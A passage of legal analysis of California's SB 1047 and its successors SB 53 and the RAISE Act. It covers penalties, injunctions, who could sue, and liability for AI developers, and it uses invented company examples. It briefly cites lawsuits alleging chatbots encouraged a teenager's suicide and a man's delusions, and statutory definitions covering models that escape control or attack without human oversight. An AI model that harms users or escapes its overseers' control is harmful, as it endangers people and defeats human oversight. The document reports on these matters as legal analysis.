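Paragraph (3) seems to contain a drafting mistake. It penalizes auditors for violating a paragraph on publishing the audit report, but that paragraph gives its duties to the developer. The rule against lying in an audit report is in the paragraph after it. The mistake would have made little difference, because paragraph (3) also covered auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the other audit rules, which would have included knowingly lying.

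### The $500 million condition in Vox

Kelsey Piper wrote in Vox that companies that did not take the required safety measures would be liable if their AI system led to a "mass casualty event" or more than $500 million in damages. This is a better summary than Simon Last's because it makes liability depend on a company's failure to comply. But it treats the $500 million figure as a condition of liability, when the figure comes from the bill's definition of critical harm and does not appear in its enforcement rules.

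Some readers argued about the sentence online. One quoted the penalty clause and pointed out that a company could owe 10 percent of its computing costs for a violation that caused a single death. A defender of the article replied that the bill defined critical harm as harm on a huge scale, so to be liable a company at least had to be careless about whether its model could do $500 million of damage. The first reader answered that a company can fail to take reasonable care against a catastrophe even if none happens.

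The first reader was right about the text. The $500 million figure helped define what developers had to guard against, but a developer could be liable for breaking that duty even if the resulting harm was much smaller. Similarly, a driver who speeds past a school breaks a rule meant to protect children, and still has to pay if the only damage is to a parked car.

The defender also said that a developer could be sued if its model had caused more than $500 million of harm or if the developer had broken the bill's transparency rules. The first part was wrong, because harm alone did not make a developer liable.

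The defender did have a point about how the duty limited the penalty. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked the kind of harm that occurred. In a textbook example, a man hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on somebody's foot. The man was careless because the gun might go off, so he is not liable for the bruised foot. A court could have limited SB 1047's penalties similarly.

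Suppose a company skipped its tests for cyberattacks, and a criminal then used the model to lock a dentist's computers. Though small, this is the kind of harm the tests were supposed to help prevent, and safeguards against large attacks might well have stopped it, so the penalty would probably have been available. If the same model gave a cook bad advice and a kitchen burned down, the missing tests would have had nothing to do with the fire.

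The first reader's example has this problem. The reader imagined a self-driving car that kills somebody, made by a company whose safety protocol is much worse than its competitors'. If the car's cameras failed to detect a pedestrian, a better plan for preventing biological attacks would not have saved the pedestrian, so the Attorney General could not have shown that the violation caused the death. The reader also doubted whether the bill covered self-driving cars, and it would have covered them only if their models were above the thresholds for covered models.

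### Court orders before any harm

Brookings wrongly states that the Attorney General could sue only "once critical harm is imminent or has already occurred". The penalty clause required harm of the listed kinds, which did not have to be critical harm, and paragraph (4), on injunctions, had no harm condition.

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that supported the bill, also misdescribed the change. Its *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, citing TechCrunch, reported that the Attorney General could now "only sue for injunctive relief after an event". In fact, the Attorney General could have sought mainly an injunction before an event, and penalties and damages as well after one. The article appeared the day after the bill left the Appropriations Committee, apparently before the Legislature had printed the amended text. Brookings published its commentary in late September,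 when the enrolled text was more than three weeks old.

The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* was more accurate. It explained that most fines required harm or an imminent risk, and listed injunctions separately without that condition.

Suppose an audit in February 2026 had shown that a company was selling access to a covered model it had never tested to see whether it could help with cyberattacks. The Attorney General could have asked a judge to order the company to run the tests, or to suspend access until it had done so, even if nobody had been hurt.

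The judge could have refused an injunction. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, meaning injury that money cannot put right. He called this bar "high but reachable when truly necessary". The injury does not need to have happened yet. A company about to release a model that could help terrorists make a virus would be a strong candidate for an injunction, unlike one that had filed its annual statement a week late.

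Calvin may have made the bar sound higher than it would have been for the Attorney General. In a 1983 case about a hazardous waste site, the California Supreme Court ruled that when a government body seeks a temporary injunction under a law that specifically provides for injunctions, and will probably win the case, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can try to rebut this by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm. An AI company could often have made that argument, since it might lose many customers by withdrawing a popular model for several months.

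Injunctions would have mattered most for models whose weights a company planned to publish, since no court order could have recalled the downloaded copies. The Attorney General would have needed to learn of the release and go to court before it happened, but the bill did not require developers to announce releases in advance. They would have had to send a statement of compliance within 30 days after the release.

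Damages were the other remedy with no express harm condition, but the Attorney General could not have recovered them for a violation that hurt nobody. A company that broke the rules without causing harm or danger would mainly have faced a court order, a declaration that it had broken the law, and the state's legal costs. A company that expected nothing worse might well have put off complying until someone noticed the violation.

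### How large the penalties could be

The penalty in paragraph (1) depended on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained with $150 million of computing power, the limits would have been:

First violation: 0.10 × $150 million = $15 million

Subsequent violation: 0.30 × $150 million = $45 million

These were maximums, and a court could have imposed less. The calculation used average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training. A company that trained the model on its own chips for $90 million would have faced a limit of $15 million if renting the same computing power would have cost $150 million. An earlier version of the bill had used the company's own development costs, excluding labor. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, approved of the change because it prevented "Hollywood Accounting", the film industry's habit of making profitable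 films look unprofitable.

Salaries, data and earlier experiments did not count toward the total unless they were part of the computing power used to train the model. The maximum penalty also did not rise with the harm. For the $150 million model, it would have been $15 million whether the company's violation led to a $600 million blackout or $3 million of damage, although the Attorney General could have sought damages as well.

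The bill did not define a "subsequent" violation. The term ordinarily means a violation that happens after an earlier one, perhaps after a court has ruled on the earlier one. But if a court had treated two broken duties in the same incident as a first and a subsequent violation, the maximum penalty for the incident would have been $60 million.

A company could not easily have avoided the penalty by putting the model in a subsidiary that owned nothing else. If affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability, and this would have frustrated recovery, the court would have had to hold them jointly liable as far as the law allowed. The penalties would have gone into a state fund for law enforcement, not to the victims.

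### Stolen weights and a $3 million attack

Suppose a company called Dogwood trains a covered model with $150 million of computing power and keeps the weights on a server that a former contractor can still log in to. In October 2026, thieves buy the contractor's password, copy the weights, and remove the model's safeguards. They use the model to break into the network of a company that runs forty dental clinics, then use ransomware to encrypt the clinics' records. The clinics pay a $1 million ransom and lose another $2 million on repairs and canceled appointments.

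Nobody dies, and the damage is $3 million, below the $500 million threshold, so this is not a critical harm. If Wiener's or Piper's statement had been right, the Attorney General could not have held Dogwood liable.

But Dogwood would probably have broken section 22603(a)(1), which required developers to have reasonable cybersecurity protections against unauthorized access to the models they controlled. The protections had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including attacks by sophisticated hackers. Dogwood left a former contractor's account open, a basic mistake that even unsophisticated hackers could exploit. It might not have broken the rule if its security had been excellent and a foreign intelligence service had spent a year defeating it.

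Unlike the duties on testing and release, this duty did not mention critical harm. Dogwood could have argued that the whole bill was about catastrophes and that its security only had to be good enough to prevent them. This argument would not have helped much, because the thieves took the complete model, and terrorists could have taken it through the same open account.

For the penalty, the Attorney General would also have had to prove that the violation caused a listed kind of harm. The locked computers and the ransom would probably count as harm to property or theft. Whether the open account caused them is a harder question. The security rule was meant to prevent theft of the weights, so Dogwood could not simply have blamed the thieves. But, as with Cedar's model, the $3 million would count against Dogwood only if the thieves could not have carried out the same attack with a free model.

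The Attorney General could also have relied on the theft of the weights. The penalty clause covered bodily harm to "another human", but it did not require that stolen property belong to someone else. Read literally, it allowed the state to fine Dogwood for carelessly letting thieves steal its own weights. Dogwood would have replied, sensibly, that the Legislature cannot have meant to fine the victim of a theft when nobody else was hurt. But the bill listed theft and "misappropriation" of weights among the incidents that worried its drafters.

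The Attorney General might have had a better argument under the clause on threats to public safety. If Dogwood's tests had shown that the model could help people attack water systems without its safeguards, then leaving it where thieves could copy it was arguably an imminent threat, even before the attack on the clinics. The argument would have been weak if the tests had shown that the model could do little harm.

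Dogwood might also have broken the 72-hour rule for reporting safety incidents. Theft of weights counted as an incident only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", so the company would again have used its test results to decide whether to report. Suppose it did have to report the theft but kept quiet for three weeks. If the thieves attacked the clinics on the second day, a report made on time might have come too late to help, in which case the delay caused none of the harm. If they attacked on the fifteenth day, the Attorney General could have argued that a timely report would have given investigators time to find them. This would have been difficult to prove, but if the argument succeeded, Dogwood might have faced a second penalty.

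The result would have depended on the version of the bill and how far events had gone. The table assumes that the events happen in 2026 or later and that Dogwood's violation caused the damage.

| What happens | June 5 text | Enrolled text | Wiener's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee reports the open account before anyone steals the weights | Penalty possible; injunction only if there is an imminent risk | Injunction possible; penalty only if there is an imminent risk | No lawsuit |
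| Thieves use the weights in the $3 million attack | Penalty, injunction and damages possible | Penalty, injunction and damages possible | No lawsuit |
| Thieves use the weights to cause a $700 million blackout | Penalty, injunction and damages possible | Penalty, injunction and damages possible | Lawsuit possible |

The security violation behind the attack on the clinics would have carried a maximum penalty of $15 million under both texts, plus any damages. If Dogwood then left another account open and a second gang used it to steal the weights and attack somebody else, the maximum for that violation would have been $45 million, even though neither attack caused a critical harm.

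## The claim by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator of new liability for developers

Wiener's sentence about catastrophes was part of an argument over whether SB 1047 would create new liability. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, which invest in technology start-ups, said it would. Wiener answered that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, and that only the Attorney General could sue under the bill. Both sides were largely right, because the bill gave injured people no new right to sue but added duties, penalties and a new plaintiff to developers' existing liability.

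### What the two firms said

In June 2024, Y Combinator wrote to the chairs of two Assembly committees, Judiciary and Privacy and Consumer Protection, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Roughly 140 AI start-ups signed the letter. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quotes its argument that responsibility for misuse lay with the people "who abuse these tools", not the companies that built them. Y Combinator warned that holding developers liable for "unintended misuse" could discourage investment in AI research.

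Andreessen Horowitz made a broader claim the same week. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview on the firm's website, general partner Anjney Midha (2024) argued that the bill made developers responsible for "any misuse of their models", even after somebody else had modified them. He compared this to making car manufacturers liable for every accident by a driver who had altered the car. Like Ng's comparison to electric motors, this leaves out the severity of the harm and the manufacturer's conduct.

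Midha's interviewer also spoke of "civil and in some cases criminal liability". The criminal liability was for perjury, meaning lying in the statements that developers would have had to send to the state, and the August amendments removed it.

Midha proposed "zero liability at the model layer", with the law aimed only at people who misuse models. Defeating SB 1047 would not have achieved this, because negligence law already applied to developers.

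Wiener made this point in his July 1 letter to the two firms, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He complained that neither had mentioned existing tort law, which applied to models of every size and let "any harmed party" sue. He called the liability under SB 1047 "profoundly smaller and more narrow".

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied in a letter on August 2, under the heading "SB 1047 creates new civil liability", that existing tort law does not reach very far into software because contracts between developers and users govern most disputes. The firm said the bill would add requirements for cybersecurity protections, a safety protocol, annual reviews and outside audits, all without settled standards for measuring AI safety. It also objected to the Attorney General's power to seek large penalties and the shutdown or deletion of a model, which it considered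 "well beyond existing tort law".

Three days later the legal website Lawfare published an interview, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), in which Wiener again said that the liability developers already faced was "profoundly broader" than anything in the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz was right that SB 1047 would have created new liability for developers, even if that liability was much smaller than what they already faced. The bill stated that its duties were "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a developer would have faced both the old liability and the new. No private plaintiff could have sued a company merely for failing to hire an auditor, and tort law has no penalty based on the price of computing power.

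### How much existing law already covered

The firm's argument about contracts relied on *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), in which a homeowner sued his bank for mishandling his requests to change the terms of his loans. The California Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim under the economic loss rule, which says that people who have lost money but suffered no injury or property damage usually cannot recover it by suing for negligence, particularly when a contract covers the matter.

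The economic loss rule protects AI developers from many claims. If a chatbot gives a retailer a bad sales forecast and the retailer orders too many coats, the retailer normally has to rely on its contract with the developer, which probably limits what the developer owes. But SB 1047 was about deaths, wrecked equipment and similar disasters, and most victims would never have signed a contract with the developer. The rule does not stop a person from suing over a broken leg or a burned building.

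SB 1047 would have mattered more in a blackout. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled on a huge gas leak near Los Angeles that had driven thousands of residents from their homes and taken customers away from local shops. It held that businesses could not recover lost income in negligence if the leak had not injured anyone there or damaged their property.

Suppose criminals use an AI model to cause a $600 million blackout. If the model's developer was careless, the power company might recover the cost of its burned-out transformers, a hospital patient might recover for an injury, and a restaurant might recover the value of its spoiled food. The restaurant probably could not recover a week's lost sales, and such losses could make up much of the total in a long blackout. Wiener's statement that "any harmed party" could sue was therefore too broad.

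The victims would also have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, but courts can make exceptions. They do not usually require a company to protect strangers from somebody else's crime unless the company helped create the danger. Releasing a powerful model might count as helping to create it. In 2024 no California appeals court had decided the question for a catastrophe of this kind.

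Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, published on May 20, that people harmed by a model could "try to sue" and might or might not win, because this area of law was "new and unsettled". That description was better and more careful than the one he gave the two firms in July.

### Whether start-ups would have been liable

Wiener's July letter denied that the bill created new liability for start-ups in particular, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that even young AI companies routinely passed that figure, citing the many that had raised well over $100 million, including several in which it had invested. But the threshold counted only the cost of the computing power used to train a single model, while money raised from investors also pays for salaries, offices and smaller experiments.

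The firm also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. This confused which models the bill covered with who was responsible for them, since a start-up that made small changes had no duties under the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz made a similar mistake about the fine-tuning threshold in its letter. The July text covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The firm pointed out that at least three models had already passed that number, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1. But Google and Meta had trained those models from scratch, so the higher threshold of 10^26 operations applied.

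The firm was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, which Wiener's summary left out. But the amount of fine-tuning needed to become a developer under the bill would have cost about $30 million, so a company could hardly have become one by accident.

### Who could have sued under the bill

Neither firm claimed that private persons could sue under SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz based its case on the new duties and the Attorney General's remedies, and Midha did not mention private lawsuits. Li and Ng did not make the claim in their articles either. Wiener denied in his May letter that the bill allowed private lawsuits, but he named nobody who had claimed it did. He mentioned the idea mainly to show his restraint, listing it with automatic liability and state licensing among the proposals he had rejected.

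In June, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported that an adviser to Wiener explained at a town hall meeting that only the Attorney General could pursue penalties.

The bill's enrolled text supports this, though it could have been more explicit. Section 22606(a) begins, "The Attorney General may bring a civil action". No provision gave victims the same power or denied it to them. Other California laws are clearer, such as the state's 2018 consumer privacy act, which lets people sue over certain data breaches but rules out private suits based on the rest of the act.

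When a statute doesn't say whether private persons can sue under it, California courts ask whether the Legislature meant to let them. The leading case is *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund* (1988). A woman hurt in a car accident sued the other driver's insurer for failing to settle her claim promptly, an unfair practice under the Insurance Code. The California Supreme Court had allowed such suits in 1979, but it overruled that decision because neither the text nor the history of the statute showed that legislators meant to allow them. The Insurance Commissioner could still enforce the rules.

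The court applied the same approach in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010). A card dealer challenged a rule that made him share his tips with other employees, citing a Labor Code section that makes tips the property of the workers who receive them. The court held that the section did not let him sue. It first looked for clear language granting a right to sue, found the text inconclusive, and turned to the legislative history. A state agency enforced the section, and the dealer could still bring older legal claims, such as one that the casino had wrongly taken his property.

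SB 1047 would almost certainly have led to the same result. It named one enforcer, and when it allowed a group of private persons to go to court, it did so explicitly. The legislative history supports this reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told members that the Attorney General was "charged with enforcing the bill's requirements". Courts give a committee document like this more weight than Wiener's open letter, because a single legislator cannot speak for the others.

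A victim's lawyer would probably have pointed to two other provisions. Section 7 required courts to construe the act liberally, but a liberal reading of the Attorney General's powers does not give them to anyone else. Section 22608 preserved "any rights or remedies under existing law". In *Moradi-Shalal*, the court decided that a comparable Insurance Code clause on civil liability preserved existing claims without creating new ones, and the same reasoning would have applied to SB 1047.

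### Employees

Employees were the group that could go to court. Under the bill, developers and their contractors could not stop an employee from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about violations or unreasonable risks of critical harm, or retaliate against an employee who did. Section 22607(b) let an employee "harmed by a violation of this subdivision" ask a court for a temporary or preliminary order, such as one restoring their job while the dispute continued.

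The drafters seem to have made another slip, because subdivision (b) contains no prohibition. They must have meant subdivision (a), and a court would probably have read it that way.

The bill defined employees broadly enough to include corporate officers, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. A professor who advised a laboratory without pay on biological weapons might therefore have qualified. The whistleblower protection also extended to reports about models too small for the bill's other rules, as long as the report concerned a company that had also trained a covered model, or one of that company's contractors.

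This right did not include damages, which employees could already seek under the Labor Code's general whistleblower protections. The bill preserved those protections.

### The Unfair Competition Law

People who cannot sue under a statute can sometimes sue under California's Unfair Competition Law instead. It prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and courts count a company's violation of nearly any other law as an unlawful practice. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let bank customers sue under it over alleged violations of a federal law on savings accounts, although Congress had repealed the part of that law that let customers sue.

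Such suits would probably have been allowed. The developer would have argued that they defeated the Legislature's choice of a single enforcer, but *Rose* distinguishes the lack of a private right of action from a clause that forbids private suits, and SB 1047 had no such clause. Under section 22606(e), the enforcement section "does not limit the application of other laws".

California's Unfair Competition Law would have been of little use to disaster victims. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that the unfair practice cost them money or property. Even then, they can get only a court order and the return of what the defendant took from them, not damages. The power company in the blackout example could have asked a judge to make the developer carry out its safety tests, but it could not have recovered the price of its transformers because it had never paid that money to the developer.

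Public prosecutors have more power under this law. The Attorney General, district attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can sue for civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation without proving that anybody suffered harm.

Suppose a company sold 10,000 customers access to a covered model that it had never tested. If a court counted each sale as a violation, the maximum would be:

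10,000 × $2,500 = $25 million

That is more than the $15 million maximum for a first violation under SB 1047 if the computing power used to train the model cost $150 million. It would also have been available before any harm or imminent threat, although the August amendments had deliberately withheld the bill's own penalty until one of those occurred.

A developer would have had a reasonable argument that this specific limit should prevail over a general law. The prosecutor would have replied that section 22606(e) covered this situation. Judges also have wide discretion over how to count violations and how large a penalty to impose for each, so the total penalty might have been far smaller. Still, Wiener and his adviser were describing the bill on its own when they said only the Attorney General could enforce it. A district attorney could have used another law to punish the same conduct.

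The bill referred to the Unfair Competition Law in one place, section 22607(a)(3), which prohibited false or misleading statements about a safety protocol if they violated the part of the Business and Professions Code that includes that law, or any other state law. A customer who paid for a model because of a false safety claim could already have sued to get the money back.

### How a violation could have helped an injured person

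A victim who sued for ordinary negligence could also have used a violation of SB 1047 as evidence. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, set out in section 669 of California's Evidence Code, courts presume that a defendant was careless if it violated a statute and the violation caused an injury. The injury must be of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim must belong to the group it was meant to protect.

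In the invented example of Birch, the company skipped its biology tests before terrorists used its model to make a virus. Without SB 1047, a victim's family would have to persuade the jury that a reasonable company would have run those tests. With the bill in force, the family could have shown that the law required an assessment, that Birch had not done a proper one and that the attack was the kind of disaster the bill was meant to prevent. The jury would then have had to treat Birch as careless unless Birch proved that it had done what a sensible company trying to obey the law would have done.

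The family would still have had to prove that Birch owed them a duty and that the missing tests made a difference. The presumption also would not have helped them in a dispute over the duty to take "reasonable care", because a jury would have to find Birch careless before it could find a violation. The specific requirements, such as testing and keeping records, would have helped them more.

Those records might have mattered as much as the presumption. The bill required developers to keep detailed test results for as long as a model was available and for five years afterward. It exempted safety protocols and audit reports from public records requests, but an injured person could still have demanded documents from the developer during a lawsuit. They could have learned what the company knew about its model's dangers, which is often difficult to discover.

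An early version of SB 1047 would have had a new state office draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a covered model's hazardous capability, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2024 hearing. This shows that the drafters expected injured people to sue under tort law and wanted to influence how juries judged the developers. The enrolled text no longer had this provision.

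Wiener presented the bill's influence on tort law as an advantage for developers, arguing in his May letter that SB 1047 "helps clarify what reasonable care requires". A company that met the bill's requirements would have had good evidence that it took reasonable care, though not a complete defense, since California juries can find that a reasonable company would have done more than the law demanded. The same clarity would also have made a company that ignored the requirements more likely to lose private suits. Andreessen Horowitz could have argued on this basis that the bill would increase private liability, but it did not do so in its section on civil liability.

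### For whom the Attorney General could have recovered damages

The firm's list also omitted damages. The March version let the Attorney General seek "monetary damages to persons aggrieved", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The enrolled text has only "Monetary damages" and does not specify who would receive them.

On one reading, the state could have recovered only its own losses, such as the cost of sending emergency crews to a blackout, which would explain why the drafters removed the reference to other people. Wiener's May letter to the AI community supports a broader reading, because he wrote that the Attorney General could seek damages "on behalf of the public". On that reading, the state could have collected compensation for victims and presumably passed it on, though the bill set out no procedure for doing so.

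The difference could have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose that $250 million of the blackout's $600 million in losses was lost sales at shops and restaurants that had no physical damage. The owners could not normally recover that money in negligence. If the Attorney General could have recovered it for them, SB 1047 would have created a large new liability, and the remedy would not have depended on how much the developer spent on computing. But a court might have decided that the Legislature did not mean to abandon the economic loss rule by using two words.

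Under the broader reading, victims could still have sued on their own, because the bill preserved their existing rights. Courts would not have let them collect twice for the same loss, but a developer might have had to defend two cases over the same disaster.

| Who wanted to sue over a violation | Under SB 1047 itself | Under other California law |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Yes, for penalties, court orders and damages | Yes, under the Unfair Competition Law |
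| District attorney | No | Probably, under the Unfair Competition Law |
| Injured person, or company with damaged property | No | Yes, for negligence, with the violation as possible evidence |
| Business that lost only sales | No | Usually not for damages |
| Employee who suffered retaliation | Yes, for a temporary or preliminary order | Yes, under the Labor Code |

### Private suits without the bill

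Events since the veto support Wiener's point that people did not need SB 1047 to sue AI companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, whose fourteen-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, sued Google and the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence and product liability. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether they were at fault.

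In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over their son's suicide. They claimed that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI had been negligent, and they also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California courts that November.

A suit filed in December 2025 resembles the disputes over SB 1047 more closely, because the victim was not the user. A man in Connecticut killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions about her. She had no contract with either company, and her death is not a purely economic loss, so the limits that Andreessen Horowitz described would not help the defendants much. They can still dispute whether they owed her a duty and whether the chatbot caused the killing. At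 the start of 2026, the California suits were in their early stages.

SB 1047 would not have covered any of these deaths as critical harms. The suits also leave open how a court would treat a developer after a terrorist attack. A chatbot that talks to a vulnerable teenager for months is the company's own product in ordinary use, whereas a terrorist may have altered a downloaded model and hidden what he was doing. But these cases show that "zero liability at the model layer" would have required a change in the law. California moved slightly in the other direction with a 2025 statute that bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

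### SB 813 and the proposal for immunity

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which California legislators considered in 2025, would have taken developers much closer to what Midha wanted. It would have had the Attorney General designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification at the time of the injury would have been a defense to everything except intentional misconduct in a suit over personal injury or property damage.

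The committee objected strongly, giving the example of a company that bought certified software for its self-driving cars, noticed serious safety problems and put the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the software's developer. The committee also worried that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. Fathom, the organization sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

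The committee thought SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard for AI companies, while SB 813 would have set a maximum, because a developer that had done enough to obtain a certificate would have had little legal reason to do more.

CalChamber, which had spent much of 2024 warning about developers' liability, also opposed SB 813. Its objections had little to do with victims and concerned vague terms, the choice of the Attorney General and the exclusion of industry from the certifying organizations. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, opposed the immunity itself. They argued that courts could already consider whether a company had met a good safety standard, and that victims should not lose their rights because a certifier had set a poor one.

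McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a product certified to a private standard had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut with admissible evidence. This would have helped developers much less than immunity, because a plaintiff claiming negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness. The presumption was also roughly the reverse of negligence per se, under which breaking a rule in SB 1047 would have counted against the developer.

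By January 2026 McNerney had rewritten SB 813 around a state commission and independent verification organizations, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The bill became law on September 9, 2026. The official summary on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a program, due by 2028, under which a state agency will select organizations with expertise in assessing AI risks. The summary mentions neither immunity nor a presumption of due care. A developer can still show a favorable assessment to a jury, as the Consumer Attorneys had suggested, but the jury will decide how much weight to give it.

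## How SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat the same points

Wiener's second AI safety bill, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after Newsom vetoed the first. Newsom had asked a working group to suggest another approach. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized SB 1047 in *Fortune*. Wiener based SB 53 on the group's recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*.

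New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after legislators agreed to amend it. City & State New York (2025) described the changes as essentially a rewrite based on SB 53. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

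SB 53 and the RAISE Act both address points that people disputed in 2024. Some of their wording is clearer than SB 1047's, but the larger change is that they require much less of developers.

### What a developer can owe under SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law does not require reasonable care or ban the release of a dangerous model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told members in September 2025 that the bill set no particular standards for these documents and was "much narrower than its predecessor".

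SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reprints in full, lets the state fine a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its framework, failing to report a serious incident, or failing to follow its own framework. None of these violations depends on whether anybody misused a model.

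Suppose Birch and Alder, the two companies in the earlier example about an engineered virus, were large developers under SB 53. If Birch's framework promised biology tests and Birch skipped them, the state could fine it even if no terrorist ever used its model. Alder kept its promises, so it would owe the state nothing, even after 5,000 deaths. A third company could publish a vague framework that promised little, follow it, and also owe nothing. SB 1047 would have let a court consider whether that company's precautions were reasonable.

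Smaller frontier developers have some duties too, such as reporting incidents. But the penalty section mentions only large developers, so the law sets no fine for a company with $400 million in revenue that hides an incident.

Wiener's office wrote in September 2025 that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". That is accurate, because the fines are for a company's own failures to disclose or to keep its commitments, and the law does not provide for damages. People hurt by a model can still sue for negligence, because SB 53 preserves rights and remedies under existing law.

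SB 53 could still help a victim's family win a lawsuit against Birch. The family could show the jury that Birch published a promise to test and then broke it. They might also argue that Birch violated a safety statute by not following its framework, so the jury should presume it was careless. Birch would reply that SB 53 is about transparency, and the family would point to the Legislature's finding that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. No court has settled whether the presumption applies.

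### The size and kinds of harm

SB 53 replaces critical harm with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or its storage, use or release of the model, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It also has to arise from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

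- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- escapes the control of its developer or user

The threshold of 50 removes the uncertainty about "mass casualties". A robot that stabbed nine people, killing three, would clearly fall short. The new definition also applies the dollar figure to weapons, which SB 1047 did not do. If terrorists used a model's expert help to contaminate a port with nerve agent, causing $2 billion in damage but hurting nobody, the attack would now meet the damage threshold.

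The law also settles two other cases that were hard under SB 1047. Stolen money counts toward the threshold, because property includes intangible property and the law counts its loss. A fall in the value of shares does not count, so the law would not cover a fake broadcast that set off a bank run and wiped out $3 billion of shareholders' money. SB 1047 had a catch-all that might have covered that case, but this law does not.

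SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk became narrower on cyberattacks as the bill moved through the Assembly. When the committee analyzed it in July 2025, the threshold was 100 people, and the list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final law lowered the threshold but dropped "assist". If human hackers followed a model's precise instructions and shut down California's power grid, the blackout could have been a critical harm under SB 1047. Under SB 53 it is not a catastrophic risk, whatever the damage, unless the model acted without meaningful supervision or evaded someone's control.

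Legislators also changed "limited human intervention" in the July draft to "no meaningful" oversight, and shortened "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" to "a single incident". The fraud ring that replaces its staff with AI agents and checks on them occasionally could steal $1.2 billion, and its lawyers and the developer's could still argue that occasional checks are meaningful oversight. The thefts would also be thousands of incidents rather than one.

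People still shorten the definition in ways that change it. The committee's summaries described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths, and later more than 50, although both drafts also counted serious injuries. An attack that killed ten people and badly burned 60 would meet the legal test but not the threshold in the committee's summaries.

### "Materially contribute"

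SB 1047 used "materially contribute" only in its exclusion for models combined with other software. SB 53 kept that exclusion and also replaced "caused or materially enabled" with "materially contribute" as the main test of causation.

SB 53's exclusion for harms involving other software differs slightly from SB 1047's. SB 1047 excluded a harm if the model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause it. SB 53 excludes a harm if the model did not materially contribute to the harm itself. If criminals buy finished ransomware and use a model to write the messages that persuade victims to pay, the model adds nothing to the software's ability to lock computers, but it may well increase the amount victims lose.

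Neither law defines "materially", so the 2024 argument about hackers who save three months by using a model could recur, but it would matter much less. Under SB 1047, the answer could have decided whether a developer faced a large penalty, while under SB 53 it mostly decides which risks a developer has to assess and which disasters it has to report. A company that failed to report a disaster because it wrongly concluded that its model had contributed only trivially could be fined for not reporting it.

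SB 53 fixes a weakness in SB 1047's exclusion for public information. SB 1047 ruled out only covered models as alternative sources, so a developer could have pointed to a small free model that gave the same dangerous advice. SB 53 excludes a risk only if the information is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from something other than a foundation model. A foundation model can be any size, so the small free model no longer counts as an alternative source. The words "substantially similar form" also make it harder for a developer to rely on facts scattered across a dozen specialist journals if its model assembled them into a method.

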